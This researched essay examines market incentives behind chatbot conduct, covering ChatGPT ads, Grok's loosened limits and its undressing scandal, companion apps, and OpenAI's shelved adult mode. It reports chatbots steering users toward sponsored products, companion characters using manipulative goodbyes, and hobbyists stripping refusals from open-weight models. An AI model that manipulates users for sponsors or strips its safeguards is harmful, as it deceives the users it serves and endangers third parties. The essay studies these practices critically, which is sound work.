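After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the proportion of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1 point in the search group. Chatbot users had also rated their experience higher than search users did, even when the chatbot was steering them toward sponsored books, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would not detect the problem.

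Users who know about the steering can easily avoid it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged it. The new study tested short requests that users could add to counter this. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten freely available models, and to zero for two OpenAI models.

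As in the printer example, users who know this trick can keep using the free chatbot, so an honest rival gains little by teaching it. Users also have to suspect a problem before they try the trick. In the book experiment, only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, without labels, noticed any bias.

Sellers may eventually have to persuade AI agents instead of people. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag and much more likely to choose one that the marketplace called its "Overall Pick". A marketplace that sold the "Overall Pick" tag could therefore mislead agents more effectively than one that labeled its advertisements honestly. El and Zou note that simulated customers become a realistic test when the buyer is an AI model. A shopping agent might still learn from returns and reviews,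 but only if its maker builds in that ability.

Sellers can also sway an AI assistant's answers without paying its maker, by building networks of fake websites. Anthropic banned people from using Claude to build such networks to influence search engines and AI assistants, in the same policy change that relaxed its rules for campaigns.

### Advertising in chatbots today

ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, now carries ads, though under rules that forbid the kind of persuasion in the book experiment. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial in the United States on February 9, 2026. Only adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

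OpenAI labels each ad and displays it apart from the answer. It chooses the ad based on the conversation, and often past chats, but says it doesn't show those chats to advertisers. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes Altman's promise that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

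If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its ads resemble the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, which had no significant effect compared with the search page. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with an agent acting for the advertiser. These agents are closer to the persuasive chatbot with labels, which more than half of the readers followed, although the user has at least chosen to talk to a seller.

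OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, based on its pace in late August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar per user per year, so OpenAI has plenty of room to seek more. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In February, OpenAI said that it would show the most relevant ad first, and by October it was running auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

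Google had already put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, in May 2025. Anthropic still rules out ads in Claude, although Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that its stock market listing and heavy spending commitments could test that position.

There is little public evidence of how users have responded to ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample was tiny, and the survey took place before ChatGPT had any ads. In March 2026, about six weeks into its trial of ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but gave no figures. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, so ads have evidently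 not caused a mass departure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have grown faster without ads, because there is no public comparison group.

Users who dislike ads in one AI assistant can switch to another. The 170 people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.83 assistants. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models how a company decides when to show ads if its users can leave. In the model, each ad earns money now but makes the user slightly more likely to switch. As rivals improve, including ad-free ones, the company does best to show ads in fewer conversations and keep them for those where they earn the most.

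That restraint depends on users noticing the ads. A hidden bias in the answers would irritate almost nobody, so competition from Claude would do little to discourage it. Users can't check Altman's promise from their own conversations, but researchers could test it by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, from accounts with and without ads, and checking whether the accounts with ads get answers that favor advertisers.

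## What happened to AI products that loosened their limits

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, gave its chatbot Grok a sexual companion and a tool that undresses people in photographs. Users can notice such features far more easily than a hidden bias in a chatbot's answers. Usage figures show whether more people used Grok afterward, but it is much harder to tell why.

### How xAI tried to make Grok popular

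Musk left his government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported for the Washington Post that he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. In meeting after meeting, according to two people, he championed a new metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

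This target rewards long conversations more than OpenAI's goal for daily users does. An hour with a companion adds as many active seconds as 120 questions that take 30 seconds each, so a chatbot that answers quickly and well adds little toward the target.

Within weeks, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI had told the character to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", to expect the user's undivided adoration and to shout expletives when jealous. The instructions for another companion called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". xAI wrote Ani's jealousy itself, whereas some of the pressure in the audit of companion apps may have come from characters written by amateurs.

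Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grok from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that Grok's companions sent push notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios, and compared themselves with users' real friends. Spending time with a companion raised the user's "relationship level", and keeping up a streak unlocked clothing for the character.

xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped this rule, according to two people. One worker who dealt with images estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. For most of the year, xAI's safety team had only two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals employed dozens. Grok was therefore saving money on safeguards,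 as in Shleifer's argument about rivals who cut costs, while it also tried to increase use.

Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. The newspaper verified the companions' written instructions, but its account of the metric relies on unnamed people.

### The image scandal and the rise in downloads

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editing tools into X (formerly Twitter). Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

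By January 9, xAI had limited image generation to paying users, and on January 15 it restricted edits of real people. The same day, Common Sense Media found that a free account could still produce revealing images of real people fairly easily. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than on the same days in December, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, entered the top ten.

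The increase is evidence that a scandal need not scare new users away, but it doesn't show that they came for the sexual images. *Media report*, Knobloch's summary of the Post's investigation, links the rise to the attention the controversy brought. Some people might have installed Grok after first hearing of it in the news. Image editing on X was also new, and some people must have wanted it for harmless pictures. Musk was promoting a new model at the same time.

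The time of year probably explains little of the increase. According to Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, visits to general AI sites grew by only 2% in the two weeks to January 16, after falling by 10% over the holidays.

Grok had also been growing before the scandal. PPC Land reports that Grok's share of web visits to AI chatbots rose from 2.4% in October to 3.5% in January, and attributes part of this to the release of a better model, Grok 4, in July. Fortune, using Apptopia's data, reports a much larger increase in Grok's share of the app market, from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. Ani was also released during that year, so sexual content, the better model, or both may have contributed.

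xAI's own restrictions could provide a better test. In January it said it would block sexualized images of real people only in places where they were illegal. If the feature had been attracting users, downloads should have fallen more in those places than elsewhere. Researchers would have to leave out countries that blocked Grok altogether.

### Grok's use after the scandal

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and published usage figures when it prepared to go public. According to its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March, up from 89 million in December. These figures count anyone with an account who used those features at least once in 30 days, on X or in Grok itself.

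Grok's separate app was already losing users that spring. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reported Similarweb's estimate that Grok was second to ChatGPT in daily app users in January. By April, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had overtaken it.

| Measure of Grok's use | Before | After | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chatbot app market, January 2025 to January 2026 | 1.6% | 15.2% | Apptopia |
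| Share of chatbot web visits, October 2025 to January 2026 | 2.4% | 3.5% | Similarweb |
| Monthly users, including on X, December 2025 to March 2026 | 89 million | 117 million | SpaceX |
| Daily app users, March to April 2026 | 13.9 million | 12.2 million | Similarweb |

The last two rows are consistent because they cover different months, and a monthly count that includes use on X can rise while fewer people open the app each day. If the two March figures are comparable, only about one in eight of Grok's monthly users opened the app on a typical day. Many of the others may have used Grok only occasionally, or only because they came across it on X.

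Grok's web traffic also grew without its share increasing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Grok stayed at around 3% over the year, while Gemini rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude from 1.4% to nearly 8%. Constantin, describing a Similarweb report from July, lists Grok among the products whose traffic was surging. These reports can both be true because total visits to AI sites rose by 70% in a year, so a product with a constant 3% share would also have had 70% more visits.

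International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (December 2026) described Grok as having stalled after a strong start to the year. Claude's share of web visits had reached 11.7% by October. xAI has had more recent success with Grok Bot, a separate paid agent that had 800,000 weekly users by early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Musk said the cost of serving them was "unsustainably high" compared with the revenue. Grok Bot's growth is weak evidence about the earlier strategy of loosening Grok's limits, since people are unlikely to choose a paid agent because the same company's chatbot undresses people in photographs.

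### What people use Grok for

Two recent xAI employees estimated that sexual content drove "well over half" of Grok's traffic, The Information reported in June 2026 (quoted in Gruber, 2026). The sexual content includes pornographic images and videos as well as adult role-play.

This does not mean that most Grok users want pornography. If one user in ten made 15 sexual requests a day and the other nine made one ordinary request each, 62.5% of all requests would be sexual. The estimate comes from two unnamed people, and SpaceX has published nothing to confirm or refute it. Herald Business notes that the company told investors its models were making 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month but did not mention that much of this was adult content.

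Even so, a product used so much for sexual content probably has customers whom its larger rivals turn away. Some seem to care about price. According to the same report, people sent pornographic requests to Grok's coding model because it cost less than the general one. Customers like these may leave once a rival offers a cheaper model with equally loose limits.

### What the $530 million reserve covers

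SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. Complaints about Grok account for only part of that reserve, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, an early news report on it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, instead presents the reserve as a result of Grok's sexual images.

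The legal notes in SpaceX's prospectus also cover much older disputes, including a patent case that began in 2016 over Twitter's video products and a €120 million European fine over matters such as X's blue check marks. The reserve is also hard to attribute to the scandal because it is dated December 31, only the third of the 11 days in which Grok produced those 3 million images.

By August 2026 the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) again lists privacy, content moderation and patent disputes alongside Grok's images. The drop does not show that Grok had become less risky, because a reserve can shrink when the company pays claims or when its lawyers become more optimistic.

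The reserve also includes only losses that SpaceX considers probable and can reasonably estimate, so it excludes unlikely losses, however large. SpaceX did warn investors about such losses. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's statement that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to lawsuits and "user or advertiser backlash".

SpaceX could afford to pay the full $530 million. Its AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly $6.4 billion, so the reserve equals about a twelfth of one year's loss. In Alchian's account, businesses that lose money disappear, but SpaceX's satellite internet service made an operating profit of $4.4 billion that year, so Grok could survive for years even if its strategy is unprofitable.

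### Which tactics companion apps use

Companion apps also provide evidence on whether the market rewards pressuring users. De Freitas and colleagues found that most of the apps they audited answered some goodbyes with emotional pressure. They also found that messages hinting at something more to come kept people chatting longest, without making them more inclined to quit the app.

Teasers made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, although they should dominate if competition has already selected the tactics that keep customers best. Complaints that the user was leaving too soon were the most common, at 34%. Pleas not to be abandoned made up 21% and role-played restraint 13%, even though both made people much more likely to say they would quit. People's stated intention to warn others, on a 100-point scale, was 67 for restraint and 62 for the pleas, compared with 35 for a neutral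 goodbye.

Perhaps the market is too young to have eliminated bad tactics, or companies have never tested them. Customers may also differ from the people in the experiment, a cross-section of American adults who judged an imaginary app. People who seek out a jealous companion like Ani may enjoy being told not to go, so possessiveness could attract them even if it would repel most of the public.

Teasers would also be easy for a new app to adopt, because they don't depend on a long relationship with users. De Freitas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,160 people, half of whom had chatted for five minutes and half for 15, and the teaser worked equally well in both groups.

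### Products that tightened their limits

If loose limits attract users, tightening them should drive some away. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which users reacted with something like grief. Weeks later, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

This partial reversal suggests that the company worried more about losing existing customers than about disappointing new ones. Unlike new customers, existing ones had grown attached to a character and could feel that they had lost part of it. A company that avoids a risky feature from the start may therefore lose much less by its caution than one that adds the feature and later removes it.

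Replika was still among the most-downloaded companion apps when De Freitas and colleagues did their audit in 2025. Tightening its limits didn't destroy it, although the audit would not have included an app that had closed. Replika also still pressured users who said goodbye, so a company can become more cautious about sex and still manipulate its users.

Character.ai instead tightened its limits in late 2025, when it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. In May 2026 it had more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million user-made characters, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). The company evidently kept a large audience without officially letting minors chat freely.

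That total doesn't show how much the change reduced use. New adult users may have replaced teenagers who left, and teenagers who lied about their age would still be in the count. Someone who used to chat for three hours a day and now opens the app once a month still counts as a monthly user. Measuring the reduction would require Character.ai to publish hours of use by age for the months before and after the change.

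Grok also belongs in this group, because xAI tightened its limits in January. The number of app users later fell, possibly because the image tool had become less permissive. People could also have left because they were disgusted, lost interest after the publicity faded, or preferred Claude.

### New apps and uncensored models

When an established company tightens its limits, new products can offer what it no longer allows. Rijo cites the research firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. Companion apps took in $82 million in the first half of 2025, 64% more than a year earlier.

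A year later, 214 romantic and adult apps alone earned $162.8 million in six months. The two counts may define the category differently, so the growth rate is uncertain, but this part of the market is clearly growing fast. It is still small compared with the largest chatbots. At that rate, these apps would earn about $326 million a year, roughly a third of what ChatGPT was making from advertisements alone in August 2026.

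In the 2025 count, the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. If that share held in the first half of the year, the other 300 or so apps split $9 million, or about $30,000 each. The count included only apps that earned anything. By July 2026 another firm, Deepsee.io, had counted 4,346 companion apps in all, which suggests that most new entrants make little or nothing.

People can also avoid companies' limits by running a model themselves. Developers such as Meta and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Hobbyists retrain copies on examples in which the model never refuses a request, or disable the parts that produce refusals. They share the result as an "uncensored" version. The original developer cannot recall these copies, and the hobbyists may not need to earn money from them.

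Nobody can reliably measure the use of uncensored models, because copies running on people's own computers don't send usage data to anyone. Download counts include people who tried a model once, and a hobbyist's download counts the same as one by a companion app that serves thousands of customers from a single copy. Even though their share is unknown, uncensored models matter to this market because they give anyone starting an app a cheap product that rarely refuses.

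Similarweb tracks character chatbots separately from general ones, so Grok's share of web visits is not evidence about either group of entrants. In the two weeks to mid-January 2026, visits to character and chat sites grew by 5%, compared with 2% for general AI sites, but two weeks is too short to establish a trend.

### Takeover or niche

This record could mean that companies that push ethical limits take customers from cautious ones until the whole market looks like Grok. It could also mean that they attract customers whom the big companies refuse to serve, and then stop growing.

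Which reading looks right depends on the usage data. Suppose Grok scores 60 for boundary-pushing behavior and its rivals average 15. In the app market, Grok's rise from 1.6% to 15.2% would have added about six points to the share-weighted average through market selection. On the web, where Grok's share hardly changed over a year, selection would have added almost nothing. Loosening Grok's limits would still have raised the average by about one point if its score had gone from 30 to 60 at a constant share of 3%.

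Grok's gain in the app market also seems to have been partly temporary, since the app fell from second place to fifth within three months. That fall and the estimate that most of Grok's traffic is sexual better fit the reading that looser limits attract a niche. But Gemini and Claude may have gained users for reasons other than caution, since Google's reach helps Gemini and many people choose an assistant for its abilities.

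There is a good reason why small companies might push limits while large ones hold back. Suppose 5% of all chatbot users want explicit content and will move to whichever company first offers it, while 10% of the others will leave a company that does. If all users are initially spread across companies in proportion to market share, the results are very different for a leader with 60% of them and a rival with 3%:

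| Change in share of all users | Leader | Small rival |
|---|---|---|
| Gained from people who want explicit content | +2.0 points | +4.9 points |
| Lost from people who object | −5.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Total | −3.7 points | +4.6 points |

The leader already has most of the people who want explicit content and many more who might object, while the small rival has few customers to lose. Under these assumptions, the strategy stops benefiting a company once it has about a third of the market, so xAI would have a reason to make Grok more cautious if its share grew that large. A second company that copied the strategy would gain less, because the two would share the same 5%.

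These numbers are invented, and the leader's decision depends heavily on them. If fewer than 3.5% of the others objected enough to leave, even the leader would gain by offering explicit content. People can also use Grok for sexual role-play and ChatGPT for work, which would let a niche product grow without taking customers from anyone. The argument applies to conduct that some customers openly dislike. The risk of losing customers would not stop a leader from using moderate flattery or subtle teasers, since few people object to those enough to leave.

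Pressure from small rivals could still change the largest products. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that companies were loosening their limits on realistic images of real people as they tried to show that their user bases were growing. Such changes within products would not show up in market shares. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it.

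Even if Grok remains a niche product, its small market share understates the harm to the women and children in those 3 million images, who were not its customers. Most of the people who used it to digitally undress them could have kept using ChatGPT for everything else.

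## Reputation, business customers, investors and staff as restraints

Grok can survive a scandal because SpaceX can cover the losses. Most companies have more to fear, since a scandal can drive away customers, investors and staff. Economists compare a good reputation to a bond, a deposit that a company loses if people catch it breaking its promises.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will keep its promises about quality if no court enforces them. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers tell each other everything, so a company that cheats one customer loses all of them. Even then, the company will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it makes no profit on the sales it would lose. It stays honest only if its future profits are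 worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had noticed something similar about goldsmiths, who earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

Spending that a company can't recover also helps keep it honest. A company that has advertised its brand heavily would lose that investment if it cheated, so customers can take the spending as a sign that it plans to keep its promises. An AI company's data centers are a weaker guarantee, because it could rent them to someone else if its own product failed.

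In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) describes how companies acquire a reputation. A new company has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until it has proved itself, and the higher price it charges later repays the early loss. At any point it can "milk" its reputation by cutting quality and collecting the higher price until customers find out. The harder a flaw is to detect, the more profit a company must earn from honesty to resist this temptation. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, which customers may be unable to judge even after buying the product.

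A simple version of these models gives a condition for restraint. Suppose a company earns a profit of m each year by behaving honestly, and could earn an extra g by pushing ethical limits. If it does, there is a chance q that customers find out that year, and exposure ends all its profits from the next year on. Let d be the weight the company gives to profit one year later, so that $1 next year counts as d dollars today. Its future honest profits are then worth:

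m × (d + d² + d³ + …) = m × d ÷ (1 − d)

Pushing limits for a year adds g but creates a chance q of losing that future. The company therefore does at least as well by staying honest if:

g ≤ m × d × q ÷ (1 − d)

| Honest profit per year (m) | Weight on next year (d) | Chance of exposure per year (q) | Largest extra gain the company will refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 20% | 18 |
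| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.1 |

If the company makes an honest profit of 10 a year and d is 0.9, its future is worth 90, so a 5% chance of losing it has an expected cost of 4.5. The company will refuse to manipulate its users for an extra 4 a year, but not for an extra 5. If journalists and researchers raise the chance of exposure to 20%, it will refuse any extra profit up to 18 a year, which is nearly twice its honest profit.

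When d is 0.5, the company cares much less about the future, perhaps because it is impatient or doubts that it will survive. If a company has a 44% chance of closing within the year for unrelated reasons and otherwise discounts the future by only 10% a year, its d is about 0.5 (0.56 × 0.9).

The model therefore predicts that reputation will restrain struggling challengers least, because they have little to earn from honesty and may fail before they earn it. But a company that loses money today can still have a lot at stake if its investors expect large profits later.

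Reputation probably restrains well-known companies more than little-known ones. Klein and Leffler note that when a company is large, a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from it too, so bad news about it spreads faster. They also assume that a company caught cheating cannot start again under a new name, but the maker of a little-known companion app can.

### What companies lose when people find out

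Exposure rarely eliminates all of a company's profits. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 enforcement actions that American authorities brought from 1978 to 2002 against companies for misreporting their finances. They estimated that the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out.

About a quarter of that loss only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated, and another 9% reflected expected legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the other two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would offer the company worse terms in future. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

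By this estimate, lost reputation cost the average company about 25% of its market value. If exposure cost an AI company a quarter of its future profits instead of all of them, the limit of 4.5 in the example would fall to about 1.1.

The study covers only companies that the authorities caught. The researchers estimated the loss of reputation by subtracting the other losses from the total, so their figure could include the effect of anything else investors learned from the news, such as that the managers were incompetent. False accounts also deceive the investors whose trades set the share price, so a strong price reaction isn't surprising.

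Investors react quite differently when a company harms outsiders. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied 40 cases from 2001 to 2011 in which British authorities penalized listed companies or their subsidiaries. The authorities normally announced nothing until they had finished investigating and set the penalty. The researchers also removed cases that had leaked, so investors should have received all the news at once.

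In the 26 cases where a company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for wider market movements. In the 14 cases where it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, its shares rose by 0.24%, which could easily be chance. With so few cases, the true effect in this second group could still be a drop of about 2%, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

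Pollution also harms mostly outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss.

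Like people who live beside a polluting factory, the women and children in Grok's sexualized images are harmed as third parties. Reputation should protect an assistant's own users much better, at least from harm they find out about and dislike.

These studies give mixed support to the prediction about struggling companies. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies suffered smaller reputational losses, and the study of false accounts found weak evidence that companies in financial distress suffered larger losses. A struggling company may therefore lose a larger share of its value when caught, although it has less value to lose. The accounting cases were not noticeably concentrated among either small or large companies. xAI, a challenger that loosened its limits to gain users, fits the prediction, but it is only one company.

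### Why OpenAI shelved its adult mode

OpenAI faced objections from advisers, staff and investors when it planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, citing the principle "treat adult users like adults". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Erotic content was to be limited to text.

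In January 2026 OpenAI discussed the plan with its council on wellbeing, a group of eight researchers and other experts. All of them opposed it. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to get access. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI delayed it again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment. According to Crítica's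 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date in September.

The reports describe ethical, legal and commercial reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Kind | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Users could become emotionally dependent | Ethical | Advisers and staff |
| Erotic chat did not fit OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Ethical | Staff |
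| Minors would get in | Ethical and legal | Advisers |
| Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts | Legal and technical | Engineers |
| The risk to OpenAI's reputation outweighed a small gain | Commercial | Investors |
| Other products mattered more | Commercial | OpenAI itself |

The problem of minors shows how much these reasons overlap. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

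Many people would object to those errors on ethical grounds alone. But several American states had also passed or proposed laws on age checks for adult material, and OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for contributing to users' deaths. OpenAI had told investors in a document that those lawsuits were among its main business risks. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating how chatbots affect children.

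OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after its advisers unanimously opposed it, which suggests that the ethical objections were not enough by themselves. The Next Web wrote that investors' objections may have been decisive. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

That account comes from unnamed sources, and there are other explanations. Engineers were struggling to keep illegal material out of the model's answers, and OpenAI was cutting back elsewhere, closing its video app Sora in the same week. It might have dropped a feature that was hard to build and distracted from better products even if its reputation had not been at risk.

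The investors' objection makes financial sense. In the first half of 2026, romantic and adult companion apps were earning about $326 million a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* put OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a scandal that reduced it by 1% would have cost its owners $7.3 billion. Even if OpenAI had captured the entire market for these apps, it would have needed 22 years to take in that much revenue. For a small app worth $1 million, a 1% loss is $10,000, which 84 subscribers paying $10 a month would replace within a year.

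This calculation could also change. Erotic chat might have kept people using ChatGPT for everything else, which would make it worth far more than today's adult apps earn. If rivals that offered erotic chat began to take ChatGPT's ordinary customers, the same investors might start asking for it.

OpenAI has since made its product for minors stricter. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, Common Sense Media tested this version, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Most parents can read OpenAI's announcement but could not run such tests, so without outside testers OpenAI could get much of the credit for a safer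 product even if the product were still unsafe.

### What staff can do

Staff who object to a product often cannot stop it. OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025 although some of its expert testers had doubts. Futurism reports that the executive in charge of product policy told colleagues she opposed the adult mode, and that OpenAI fired her in January 2026. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she calls "absolutely false", and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public record doesn't establish whether her opposition played a part, but her departure left OpenAI with one fewer senior critic of the plan.

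Staff can also leave or refuse to work on a product. This should worry a company most when it depends on a few people whom its rivals want to hire. A company that hires mainly people who like its approach will hear fewer objections, so staff are likely to restrain a cautious company more than a reckless one.

Employees may have more influence through journalists. The New York Times relied on employees for its account of ChatGPT's flattery, and much of what the public knows about the adult mode came from people familiar with OpenAI's plans. In the model of reputation, such people raise the chance of exposure, even before a product has customers who might notice a problem. A companion app with five employees and no reporters following it faces much less of this pressure.

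### What business customers pay for

OpenAI's investors were more interested in a "super app" that combines ChatGPT with coding tools and helps businesses work differently. Selling to businesses can protect consumers too, because it gives a company more to lose in a scandal. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from consumers and 10 from businesses, with a d of 0.9 and a 5% chance of exposure. If it would lose only the consumer profit in a scandal, it will refuse gains of up to 4.5. The limit doubles to 9 if it would lose both kinds of customer, so a manipulative feature that brings in an extra 6 is no longer worthwhile.

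Business customers restrain a supplier only if they care how it treats other people. A bank may not mind what the consumer app says to a lonely user, as long as its own version is polite and accurate. If the supplier can sell a strict version to businesses and a looser one to everyone else, it risks little of its business profit and the limit stays close to 4.5. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI could not rely on that separation, because explicit content might damage its brand while it was trying to win business customers.

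Before buying an assistant, a law firm can check whether it invents court cases, and a bank can check whether it reveals one client's account to another. Both can then compare the price of a more reliable assistant with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

Flattery can also cost a company money, for example if an assistant praises a faulty sales forecast and the company orders too much stock. But whoever chooses the assistant may rely on a staff survey, and the staff may prefer the one that praises their forecasts. A better test would be to give each assistant the same flawed forecasts, present some as the user's own work, and count how often it points out the flaw.

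Some businesses want conduct that harms their own customers. A shop that pays for an AI sales agent wants it to sell more, and instructions to persuade worked well in the experiment with sponsored books. The shop might notice the manipulation in its tests and consider it a good reason to buy the agent.

A supplier's success with business customers is weak evidence that those customers value ethical conduct, because the supplier may have the best coding model or the lowest price, or its assistant may come with office software the customer already uses. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to compare contract renewals before and after a scandal at one supplier while its prices and models stayed the same. They would also have to wait for contracts to expire, because an angry customer with two years left may keep paying.

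### Why ChatGPT's market share fell

Consumers can usually leave an assistant faster than businesses can. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in June 2026, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026), though by Apptopia's measure of the app market it was already below half in January.

ChatGPT's web traffic probably grew while its share fell from 78% to 54%, because total visits to AI sites rose by 70%. If these figures describe roughly the same market and period, its visits rose by about 18%, from 78 to about 92 for every 100 visits the whole market had at the start. ChatGPT also still had more than a billion monthly users, so the fall in share doesn't mean that customers were leaving.

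Some people may have moved to those rivals because they distrusted OpenAI, but there are simpler explanations, such as Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones, a rival's better model or a more generous free plan. Some people may have chosen Claude because it carries no ads, and others because it writes better code.

Users also protested against OpenAI in early 2026, but the protests can explain little of the fall in Apptopia's data, which took place over the year to January. Even a successful boycott might be hard to see in market shares, because ChatGPT would lose only about 0.1% of its users if a million people stopped using it. A boycott by subscribers could still matter to OpenAI, which would lose $240 million a year if all million had been paying $20 a month.

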